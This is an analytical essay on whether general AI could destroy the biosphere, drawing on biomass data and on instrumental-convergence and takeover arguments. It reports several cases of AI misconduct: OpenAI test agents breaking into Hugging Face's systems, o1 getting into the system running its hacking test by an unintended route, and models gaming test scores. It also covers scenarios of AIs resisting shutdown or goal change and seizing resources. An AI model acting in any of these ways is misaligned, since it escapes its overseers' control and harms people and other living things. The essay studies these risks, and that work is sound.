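# Would general AI damage the biosphere? Long-term danger, present harm and the choice of time horizon

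## What is being claimed, and what would count as damage to the biosphere?

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than one narrow task such as reading X-rays. Some writers argue that building it would destroy much of the life on Earth, because it would produce machines, or a whole machine economy, whose goals and material needs leave no room for forests, fish and people. Others answer that this is speculation, and that the harm AI does now, including the electricity and water its data centres use, should take priority.

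People often confuse two disputes. The first is whether general AI would lead to systems that wreck the living world. The second is whether that prospect or AI's present harms should get attention first. Someone can think the danger is real but still put present harms first, believing that nobody yet knows how to reduce the danger. It is also possible to think the danger improbable and still rank it first because so much would be lost.

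In both disputes, an *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. A program told to repair a company's software, which then spends hours reading files, running tests and rewriting code, is clearly an agent, while a chatbot that answers a single question barely counts as one. *Superintelligence* means AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field, and general AI could run factories while still falling well short of that.

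An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues goals, malicious or not, that differ from what its developers or users intended. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how current models tend to put a good test score ahead of their designers' wishes. It gives the example of an attack earlier that year, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *AI takeover* is the extreme case, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans.

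### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents now do long stretches of skilled work unaided, most reliably where a computer can check the result. The research nonprofit METR grades them by task length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's score as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model should complete about half the time. (METR calls this a "time horizon", but it is unrelated to how far ahead anyone looks.) In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models now finish tasks of about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The same month, Mother Jones reported that one of Anthropic's mathematicians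 had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, made with the company's model Claude. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents also do worse on everyday work than on test suites. Inside OpenAI, they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. So at about the same success rate, agents can do tasks of a few hours in OpenAI's real work and tasks of some forty hours in METR's tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in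 AI are Wrong*, takes gaps of this kind as evidence that the well-known forecasts are far too fast.

How soon anything like a takeover could happen depends largely on whether AI speeds up its own development. Mother Jones found that people who once expected rogue superintelligence in perhaps a decade now speak of the next few years, though few of them expect disaster within months. Much of the new alarm comes from a METR report on Anthropic, which estimated that the company was developing AI very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from its own models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI then published richer data on a similar measure and found only a small increase. Sceptics add that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue.

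The warnings that Mother Jones quotes mention no species other than humans. They describe mass deaths, an overthrown government and AI systems able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Concluding that AI would also ruin the biosphere takes further argument, and it helps to know first how large the biosphere is and what people have already done to it.

### How large the biosphere is, and how much of it people already use

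The *biosphere* is all living things on Earth and the air, water and soil they depend on. Biologists measure the living part by its carbon so that they don't have to correct for water. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) used hundreds of studies to estimate the total at about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants make up about 450 billion tonnes, nearly all of it on land and much of it wood. Bacteria make up about 70 billion and animals about 2 billion. The plant figure is fairly reliable, but the bacteria figure could be wrong by a factor of ten because most bacteria live deep underground or beneath the seafloor, where few people have taken samples.

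Humans make up very little of the biosphere's mass, about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, but they have had a large effect on the rest of it. Bar-On and colleagues report that the mass of the world's plants has roughly halved since before civilisation. The mass of wild land mammals is about a seventh of what it was before the great extinctions of large animals, which began some 50,000 years ago. The total mass of mammals has still quadrupled, because cattle, pigs and people have more than replaced the wild mammals that were lost.

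The stock of living matter changes slowly, so ecologists also track the yearly growth of plants, on which nearly all other life feeds. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) compares the growth that land would support without human use with what remains after people have cleared, built and harvested. It puts the potential growth for 2020 at 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon. People harvested 10.3 billion tonnes, including crop residues and losses, and prevented another 1.4 billion by converting land, which together make up 19% of the potential growth. These figures exclude the oceans. Bar-On and colleagues note that marine growth about equals growth on land, so human land use takes or prevents something like a tenth of the planet's yearly growth.

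| Type of land, 2020 | Area (million km²) | Potential growth (billion tonnes of carbon a year) | Taken or prevented by people (billion tonnes of carbon a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 15.7 | 8.6 | 5.9 |
| Grazing land | 47.1 | 23.1 | 3.4 |
| Forestry | 19.9 | 14.5 | 1.6 |
| Built-up land | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| All land, including wilderness | 131.6 | 62.3 | 11.7 |

In these figures from Matej and colleagues, towns, roads and other built-up land cover only a little over 1% of the land surface, but building on that land prevents about two thirds of the plant growth it could support. A machine economy whose factories and power plants spread over continents would presumably prevent growth on a far larger scale. Measuring plant growth can miss other damage, however. With fertiliser and irrigation, the world's cropland grows about 10% more than the wild vegetation it replaced would have,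 yet a wheat field is a poor home for most of the species that lived there before.

Measuring damage by weight is misleading in the same way. If every wild mammal died, the biosphere would lose only about 1/80,000 of the carbon in living things, but hardly anyone would call the loss negligible. A fair account of damage has to include species and ecosystems as well as biomass.

### Why species are disappearing now

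Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, ranked the causes of biodiversity loss. They searched about 45,000 studies and kept the 163 that compared at least two causes, so that a cause would not rank higher merely because it had been studied more. Change in the use of land and sea, mainly the spread and intensification of farming, ranked first. Direct exploitation, such as fishing, logging and hunting, came second, though the difference was not statistically significant. Pollution was third, and climate change and invasive species did significantly less damage than the top two. At sea, direct exploitation ranked first and climate change second. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking, so it is a poor guide to any one place. The ranking also describes recent decades, and the researchers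 think climate change is probably the fastest-growing threat.

The severity of the losses is disputed. *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?* repeats estimates that about a million species face extinction, many within decades, and that people have significantly altered about 75% of the land. Many writers say a mass extinction is already under way, but the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens disagree. They analysed 912 species that died out over the past 500 years and found that extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since declined (Stolte 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). Most of the lost species lived on islands, where rats, pigs, goats and other introduced animals were often the cause. Wiens and Saban (2025) make a similar case for genera, or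 groups of related species, in a companion paper, *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*.

The two pictures can be reconciled because one counts species already gone and the other counts species in danger. Saban and Wiens find that most threatened species today live on mainlands and face habitat destruction, and Saban has said that the result does not excuse anyone. Species on land are lost mainly because people want the ground for something else. Farmers cleared forests to grow food, and the animals in them died as a side effect. Any harm from AI would add to these losses, and an AI that wanted land for its own purposes would be repeating their most common cause.

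### Degrees of damage

"Destroying the biosphere" can mean very different things, and much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from using the phrase for all of them.

*Local harm* is damage to particular places, such as when a mine poisons a river, a power station pollutes the air of a valley, or a data centre draws down an aquifer. It can be severe for the people and animals who live there, but it barely changes global totals, and plants and animals from nearby can often recolonise the place once the cause stops.

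*Loss of many ecosystems* means that whole kinds of forest, reef or grassland disappear across continents or oceans, along with their species. Life survives with less variety, which evolution needs millions of years to restore. Humanity has already caused some of this loss without general AI. It has halved the mass of plants and altered three quarters of the land, so further damage of this kind is plausible.

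*An Earth unfit for complex life* is a planet whose surface is too hot, too dark or too poisoned for plants and animals to survive anywhere. The strongest claims about general AI amount to this. Even then, the planet would probably not be sterile. About 15% of living matter is in the deep subsurface, mostly microbes that take from months to thousands of years to renew themselves. Machinery that ruined the surface might leave much of it undisturbed for a very long time, so "the end of all life" overstates even the worst of these cases.

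Claims of more severe damage need much more evidence. A water bill and a map can establish local harm. Anyone who claims that AI would make the Earth uninhabitable has to explain where the energy and material would come from, what would drive machines to go so far, and why nothing would stop them.

### How AI might do it

Writers describe three ways AI could damage the biosphere. In the first, a very capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to nature and takes land, energy and materials because they help with nearly any goal, a thesis called instrumental convergence. In the second, competition between firms, states or machines favours whatever expands fastest, which gradually displaces living things without anyone planning it. The third is the footprint of today's AI industry, including its mines, chip factories, power stations and data centres.

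Only the industrial footprint can be measured now, and its present effects, local harm and a contribution to climate change, are mostly at the lower end of the scale. The other two routes could in principle reach the top of the scale, but both rest on arguments about systems that don't exist yet. Human history gives the unplanned route some support, since people halved the world's plants without ever deciding to. The precedent is imperfect because farmers have a reason to stop somewhere, as they need soil, rain and pollinators, while machines may not.

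### Human extinction is a separate question

Humanity could die out without nature dying, and nature could die without humanity dying out, though warnings about AI tend to treat the two as one event. Suppose misaligned AIs killed everyone with an engineered disease that infects only humans. The biosphere would lose about one ten-thousandth of its living carbon. If the AIs then built little, other species would start to regain the fifth of plant growth on land that people now take or prevent, and many wild animals would be better off than they are today.

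The biosphere could also be badly damaged while humanity survives. People might live in sealed cities, fed from vats and greenhouses, while machines covered most of what had been forest and savanna. This would not require a takeover, or even misalignment. The AIs could be doing exactly what their owners asked, if the owners cared more about growth than about forests, so work on making AI obedient would not prevent it.

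A takeover might also leave both people and wildlife alive, if the AIs in charge had little use for the land that people and wildlife live on. So even a well-founded estimate of the chance of takeover is not an estimate of the chance that the biosphere is destroyed. The second estimate also depends on what use the AIs would have for land, water and sunlight.

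## Why would an AI with an unrelated goal harm living things?

An AI could destroy living things without disliking them. Land, water and sunlight are useful for nearly any large project, so an AI might take them for the same reason that farmers cleared forests. The argument has four premises: the AI has a goal that leaves ecosystems out, it is very good at finding ways to reach that goal, its best plans use resources that living things also need, and nothing gives it a reason to stop.

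*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources regardless of the danger to others. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016) argues that an agent trying to play good chess should seek more resources if they would help. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because all computation and physical work take space, time, matter and energy.

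The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent of nearly any intelligence could have nearly any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. The *instrumental convergence* thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Together, the theses imply that a highly intelligent AI could have no concern for forests and still have reason to clear them for the land.

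Bostrom's best-known example is an AI asked to make paperclips. It deceives the people who might interfere, amasses resources and turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) cite two earlier examples with worthier goals. Soares imagined a system for curing cancer that kidnaps test subjects, or spreads robotic laboratories "at expense of the biosphere". The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that consumes the Earth to build supercomputers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis.

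In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a machine that causes harm as a side effect of an environmental task, without hoarding anything. People ask it to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It succeeds, but the process uses up so much of the atmosphere's oxygen that the people suffocate. Land animals would suffocate too. People can set a goal for one part of the biosphere and still leave out the rest. In a radio interview that Inverse reported, Russell said that a machine with the wrong objective becomes "in effect, an enemy of the human race".

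### A goal that leaves habitat out

Stories can't show how general the problem is, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, people care about L features of the world, which might include food output, clean rivers and forest cover. A state of the world, s, is a list of numbers, one for each feature. People's satisfaction, U(s), goes up whenever any feature goes up. The features compete for resources, so only states that satisfy a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, are physically possible. Each feature also has a minimum value.

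People can't change the world themselves, so they give a machine a *proxy goal*, a measurable target that stands in for what they want but leaves some of it out. Here the target depends on only J of the L features. The machine then maximizes the target.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its floor. If a forest that the machine's target ignores were still above its floor, the machine could remove a little of it and use the freed resources to improve a feature that counts, so the state would not be final.

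This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. For every level u, the set of possible states with satisfaction of at least u must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this in simple cases. Then, however low a level of satisfaction we choose, the machine will eventually push people below it if just one omitted feature has a low enough floor. This holds whichever features the proxy goal includes and whatever method the machine uses.

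Suppose an island has 100 square kilometres of land, and its people ask a machine to maximise factory output, which is proportional to factory area. The rest of the land is habitat. The table shows the islanders' real satisfaction under two assumptions. If habitat is a luxury, satisfaction is the square root of the factory area plus the square root of the habitat area. If people can't live without habitat, satisfaction is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the two areas, which falls without limit as either area approaches zero.

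| Factory land (km²) | Habitat (km²) | Satisfaction if habitat is a luxury | Satisfaction if habitat is a necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 | 2.95 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 3.40 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 2.95 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 2.00 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | falls without limit |

The machine's score counts only factory land, so it improves with every row. Up to the halfway point the islanders gain too, and the project looks like a success. After that they lose, but output keeps rising and so doesn't show the loss. The machine clears all the habitat whether or not people need it, but the result is a catastrophe only if they do.

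Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a similar curve for a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward it only for the first two. Overall value rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. Rewarding any other pair leads to the same fall.

In the theorem, a loss counts only if people care about it. A beetle that nobody has heard of is not among the L features, so its extinction doesn't count as a loss in the model. But the short proof about the forest doesn't depend on what people value, and anything else that takes up shared resources is at the same risk as the forest.

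The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The limit on resources never loosens, so factories must eventually grow at the expense of something else. The machine also gets arbitrarily close to the highest possible score, however long that takes, and nobody interrupts it. The model therefore assumes a capable optimiser with no reason to stop, whereas most of the dispute is about whether anyone will build one.

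### Why indifference is no protection

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model to test whether an AI with no interest in forests would leave them alone. They divide the universe into regions, and their agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. A *cheap lunch* is a plan that may tie up some resources for a while but eventually returns them and yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually produce more energy than went into making them.

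An agent that is indifferent to a region never loses by taking more resources out of it than it puts in, so long as it puts in only resources that its other plans leave idle. It gains if the surplus helps it anywhere else. So an agent that is indifferent to a rainforest has no reason not to cover it with solar panels. Trade gives little protection, because in the same model the agent deals peacefully with others only while that brings in more than taking their resources by force.

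This agent cares only about the final outcome, so delay doesn't matter to it. It could spend centuries building solar panels before starting on its goal. An agent that wanted results sooner might act quite differently.

### Would most goals lead an AI to gather resources?

In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?* (published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024 as *Instrumental Divergence*), Gallow doubts that most goals would lead an AI to harm living things. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. For example, Gallow could use a billion dollars but won't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

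Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires. Every possible history of the world gets a score, with no bias towards any of them, and each score is independent of the others. Gallow proves that for any two options, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. When there are more options or several decisions in a row, he finds that the agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

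A preference for options that leave more choices later can even lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose the agent can either play safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play.

A reader of the draft objected that nothing in Gallow's models resembles gaining resources or technology now in order to use them later, which is the central idea of instrumental convergence. Gallow answered that the proof covers complete plans as well as single acts, at least for an agent that sticks to its plan, so any two plans are equally likely to be the better one. He said he didn't know how the biases would balance out in the reader's own example, because plans that begin by gaining power are more numerous but also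 less predictable. The reader accepted the proof but said the relevant question was instead how many of the *best* plans begin by gathering resources.

The reader is right, as a version of one of Gallow's examples shows. An agent can take one prize today, or wait and choose among nine others tomorrow. If its preferences are random, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes. But today's prize will be its favourite of the ten only one time in ten, so nine out of ten such agents will wait. Similarly, if gathering resources opens up more outcomes than it closes off, most agents with random preferences will gather resources, even though no complete plan is favoured over any other.

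Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines when an agent with a randomly chosen goal would seek power. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of odds over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly does, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept some risk to reach it.

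Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and there may then be no clear way to rank the options by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any single outcome to a 25% chance, leaving the others at one in twelve each. An agent that would be happy with nine of the ten outcomes should choose the first option, because ruling out the bad outcome guarantees a good one. An agent that would be happy with only one should choose the second, because a 25% chance is better than one in nine. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

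The thesis is most useful for predicting the behavior of an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since almost any goal is easier to reach with that much power. It is much less useful for an AI surrounded by capable rivals, because grabbing power would be risky and use up resources. The argument is therefore strongest for a single superintelligence that could overpower everyone else, and no such system exists to study.

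### Goals with an end, and people who intervene

Gallow describes an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building factories first would only delay the milk. By contrast, an agent in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* has the even more modest-sounding goal of keeping a single button pressed for as long as it can. It would do best to surround the button with fortresses and store energy to maintain them.

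Gathering resources helps an AI only if the benefit comes before the job is done. Suppose an AI would need 30 years to cure a disease with the laboratories it has. It can double its laboratories every year, and each doubling makes the research twice as fast. Doubling them once before starting cuts the total time to 16 years. Four doublings give the shortest total, with four years of building and a little under two years of research. A fifth would take more time than it saved. A finite goal can therefore justify a lot of expansion, sixteenfold in this case, but the expansion stops. Goals such as making as many of something as possible, or keeping something going for as long as possible, have no stopping point. A finite goal has none either if the AI can never be sure enough that it has finished.

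Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain on a suitable proxy goal is a real gain if the machine holds every unmentioned feature constant, but nobody has a complete list of those features. They also show that people can do well by stepping in to revise the goal as they go, as the islanders could by changing the machine's target once half the land was gone. This works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't stop them from changing its goal. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective, which he argues would make them more likely to defer to people.

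Gallow's results are less reassuring about whether an AI would let people change its goal, because the one item on Bostrom's list that he largely upholds is an AI's bias towards keeping its desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, disputes even that, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. But even if an AI accepted correction, the people in charge would use it to protect only what they wanted to protect. If the islanders didn't care about habitat, they would have no reason to step in.

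### Goals learned from human text

The agents in these examples care about only one thing. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent that cares about many things, as people do, won't necessarily seize power just because it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The catastrophic version of the argument requires agents that care so little about everything else that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment in order to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without destroying every rival because they care at least somewhat about foreigners' welfare.

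How much habitat a little concern for nature would save depends on how the machine values land. If the island's machine gave habitat a tenth of the weight it gave factories, it would keep about one square kilometre of habitat on the square-root scale and about nine on the logarithmic scale. For the planet as a whole, much depends on how much an AI would have to give up to spare the Earth.

Thorstad also thinks that goals like "cure cancer at any cost" belong to an older picture of AI, in which programmers had to write the goal as a formula. In Russell's version of the cancer case, an AI gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test millions of compounds. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then proposed this plan. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that a system that has learned from text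 on nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to misunderstand people so badly.

The exchange is good evidence that the model understood the request, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do with real laboratories, because the model gives up nothing by refusing in a conversation. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why such break-ins are wrong. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found many cases of AI systems that satisfied a goal as stated but not as intended. It found no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power, and called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". Tests of side effects in trained agents are more direct evidence of how an agent would act than a chat is.

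Human values are a doubtful safeguard for other species. The civilisation that produced the training text also halved the mass of the world's plants. An AI that learned its priorities from people might refuse to give anyone tumours but still clear a forest to build a useful factory.

### How much the argument proves

The argument shows that ecosystems will lose out if an AI optimises hard for a goal that leaves out living things, whatever that goal is, and if more resources keep helping it, the easiest resources to get are those that living things use, and nobody stops it. Arbital, which presents instrumental convergence sympathetically, states that the thesis describes what possible agents would do by default and does not predict what any laboratory will build. Developers could deliberately make agents that don't gather resources. An agent could also value something that others would use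 up, just as someone who treasures an oak won't cut it down for timber.

The thesis also gives weaker support to more specific predictions. Arbital notes that predicting an agent will acquire resources is far safer than predicting it will mine them with pickaxes, since a capable agent may well find a better method. Clearing the Amazon is also a specific method, so predicting it would require showing that the land there is worth more to the AI than deserts, the seabed or other planets, after accounting for the resources needed to reach each.

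Estimating the probability of the outcome would require evidence about the goals that AI systems actually acquire. Another reader of Gallow's draft objected to any claim about what "most goals" imply, because there is no natural way to count goals. On this view, the distribution that matters is the one that training produces, and it is far from obvious that training produces many dangerous goals.

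## Would a superintelligence spare the Earth because sparing it is cheap?

Some people who want AI developed faster argue that a superintelligence able to build things in space would leave the Earth alone whatever its goals were, because the planet would hardly be worth taking. Almost all of the Sun's light misses the Earth, and Mercury, Mars and the asteroids hold far more metal than people have ever mined.

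Nate Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for living things could use both the Sun and the forests for energy. It would burn living matter whenever doing so gave more energy than gathering it took. It might also build a *Dyson sphere*, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun that catches nearly all of its light, and the Earth would then freeze even if the AI left the forests alone. Soares adds that the AI would also have a reason to kill people, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and getting rid of them may be easier than guarding against a rival.

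### How much sunlight the Earth takes

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, puts a price on leaving a gap in the shell. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share of the light is therefore

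πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light.

Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77. Arnault would never miss the money, but a stranger who asked him for it would probably not get it. He would spend $77 on something he wanted, and a superintelligence that wanted a living Earth would likewise spare it. But having plenty does not by itself give either of them a reason to give some up.

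Sparing the Earth could mean giving up more than 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, because that figure includes only the light that lands on the Earth. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, so a shell halfway between the Sun and the Earth would need a gap about 55 Earths wide for the whole Sun to shine on us. That gap would let out about 5 parts in a million of the Sun's light. Collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed the Earth, but the AI would have to design its shell to let sunlight reach us.

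### How much energy living things hold

Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on a square metre. He says he hasn't redone the calculation for years, but it is easy to check.

*Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) puts the chemical energy in living matter at about 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon. The world's living matter contains 550 billion tonnes of carbon, so it holds about 2 × 10²² joules. According to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the planet and the year. That comes to about 1 × 10²² joules a day, so all living matter holds about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in two days.

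Land, however, holds far more living carbon than the oceans, and its surface absorbs less sunlight per square metre. Bar-On and colleagues put about 470 billion tonnes of living carbon on land and only 6 billion in the oceans, which cover 71% of the Earth's surface. *The energy balance over land and oceans* (Wild and colleagues, 2015) estimates that the land surface absorbs 136 watts of sunlight per square metre and the ocean surface 170.

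| Area | Living carbon (billion tonnes) | Energy in living matter (million joules per m²) | Sunlight absorbed in a day (million joules per m²) | Days of sunlight in living matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 470 | 111 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| Oceans | 6 | 0.6 | 14.7 | 0.04 |
| Whole globe | 550 | 38 | 20.7 | 1.8 |

(The bottom row includes microbes deep underground and sunlight that the air absorbs. The other rows leave both out.)

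Soares's figure is about right for land. If solar panels also captured the light the ground now reflects, the ratio would fall to about seven. For the planet as a whole, his figure is more than five times too high, because marine life stores only about an hour's worth of sunlight.

Each year, an average square metre of land absorbs nearly 40 times as much energy from sunlight as an AI would get by burning everything alive on it, which it could do only once. The land would therefore be worth much more to an AI for its sunlight than for the fuel growing on it, as it was to farmers.

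The value of living matter as fuel depends on the size of the AI's economy. Schramski and colleagues put humanity's energy use in 2013 at about 0.53 × 10²¹ joules, and at that rate the energy in living matter would last about 36 years. In about 50 millionths of a second, the Sun gives off as much energy as living matter contains. An AI with a Dyson sphere would have no use for forests as fuel, but before it could build the sphere it would have to pass through a stage with industry on today's scale, when it might find them useful.

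### Could people pay for their sunlight?

People might hope to trade their work to a superintelligence for the Earth's sunlight. The usual argument for this relies on the law of comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's result that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

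The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both countries will go on existing. It doesn't cover whether one country would gain more by seizing the other. Suppose an AI could use the Earth's sunlight to make 100 units of something it wants, while people living on that sunlight could make at most 5 units for it. The AI would trade for the 5 units if it couldn't take the sunlight, but if it could, trading would leave it with at least 95 fewer units than taking the sunlight would.

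Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived, because a horse's work may be worth less than the hay it eats. Soares thinks the horses that are no longer economically useful are still here because some people enjoy having them around.

Most wild species are in a weaker position than horses were. Pollination, clean water and fertile soil are worth a great deal to people, but a machine economy could probably do without them. An AI might value a rainforest for what it could learn there, but it would have less reason to preserve the forest once it had recorded the species and their genes.

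### Would any AI want all of the sunlight?

An AI content with a few gigawatts would not threaten the Earth's energy supply. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at such a system, since an AI that gives up on hard problems earns less than one that keeps trying. As an example of this persistence, he cites a hacking test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. When the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, the model found an unintended way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the program and had it print the secret text that the test required.

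The episode is good evidence that training on hard problems makes models persistent, but much weaker evidence that they would seek unlimited energy, because o1's task ended once it had the text.

Yudkowsky has two further arguments for expecting an AI with no natural stopping point. If training leaves an AI with a hundred different goals, a little more energy will probably always help with at least one of them. And even an AI that minimizes its own effort might build a successor that doesn't, because that could take the least effort. Both arguments are plausible, but they concern the goals of systems that nobody has built.

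### How little would an AI have to care?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano also fears an AI takeover, but thinks the chance that it would kill billions of people is more like 50% than 99%. In a reply to Soares, he guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. That gain is so small that even a very weak preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would matter more. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would willingly spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment or treating fictional characters well.

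He also thinks a Dyson sphere is less likely to kill people than the by-products of rapid industrial growth, which could ruin the Earth's climate much sooner. He guesses that keeping the planet livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. Burning the biosphere for fuel would save it far less time than that.

In the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people and the oceans boil away as coolant, according to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*. This is also death by industrial by-product, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. They still disagree about whether the AI would care enough to prevent it.

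Christiano's comparison with human spending is less reassuring about nature than about people. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income on conservation, but it still cleared the forests because leaving them standing meant giving up valuable farmland. A weak preference protects something only when protecting it requires little sacrifice. Sparing the Earth would be a small sacrifice only for an AI that can expand elsewhere, and until its machines leave the planet, it has only the Earth's resources to use.

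### What sparing the Earth would cost

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written in 2025 for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would delay the AIs' industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Preserving the Earth as well would use more resources, but probably still less than a billionth of what the AIs could eventually reach.

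A rough check supports the figure of one billionth. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A probe leaving today at close to the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of distance, a year's delay loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of the reachable volume, or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion. Greenblatt has elsewhere estimated that sparing the Earth would cause a delay of under three years, and probably under one. Even three years would lose only about half a billionth of the reachable volume.

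He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people would die, averaging over the possible outcomes, and that there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The table gives his estimates for each cause, all assuming a takeover.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people on average |
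| AIs that want to kill people, or to alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5%, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | about 25% of people on average |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings the average share of people who die to 50%.

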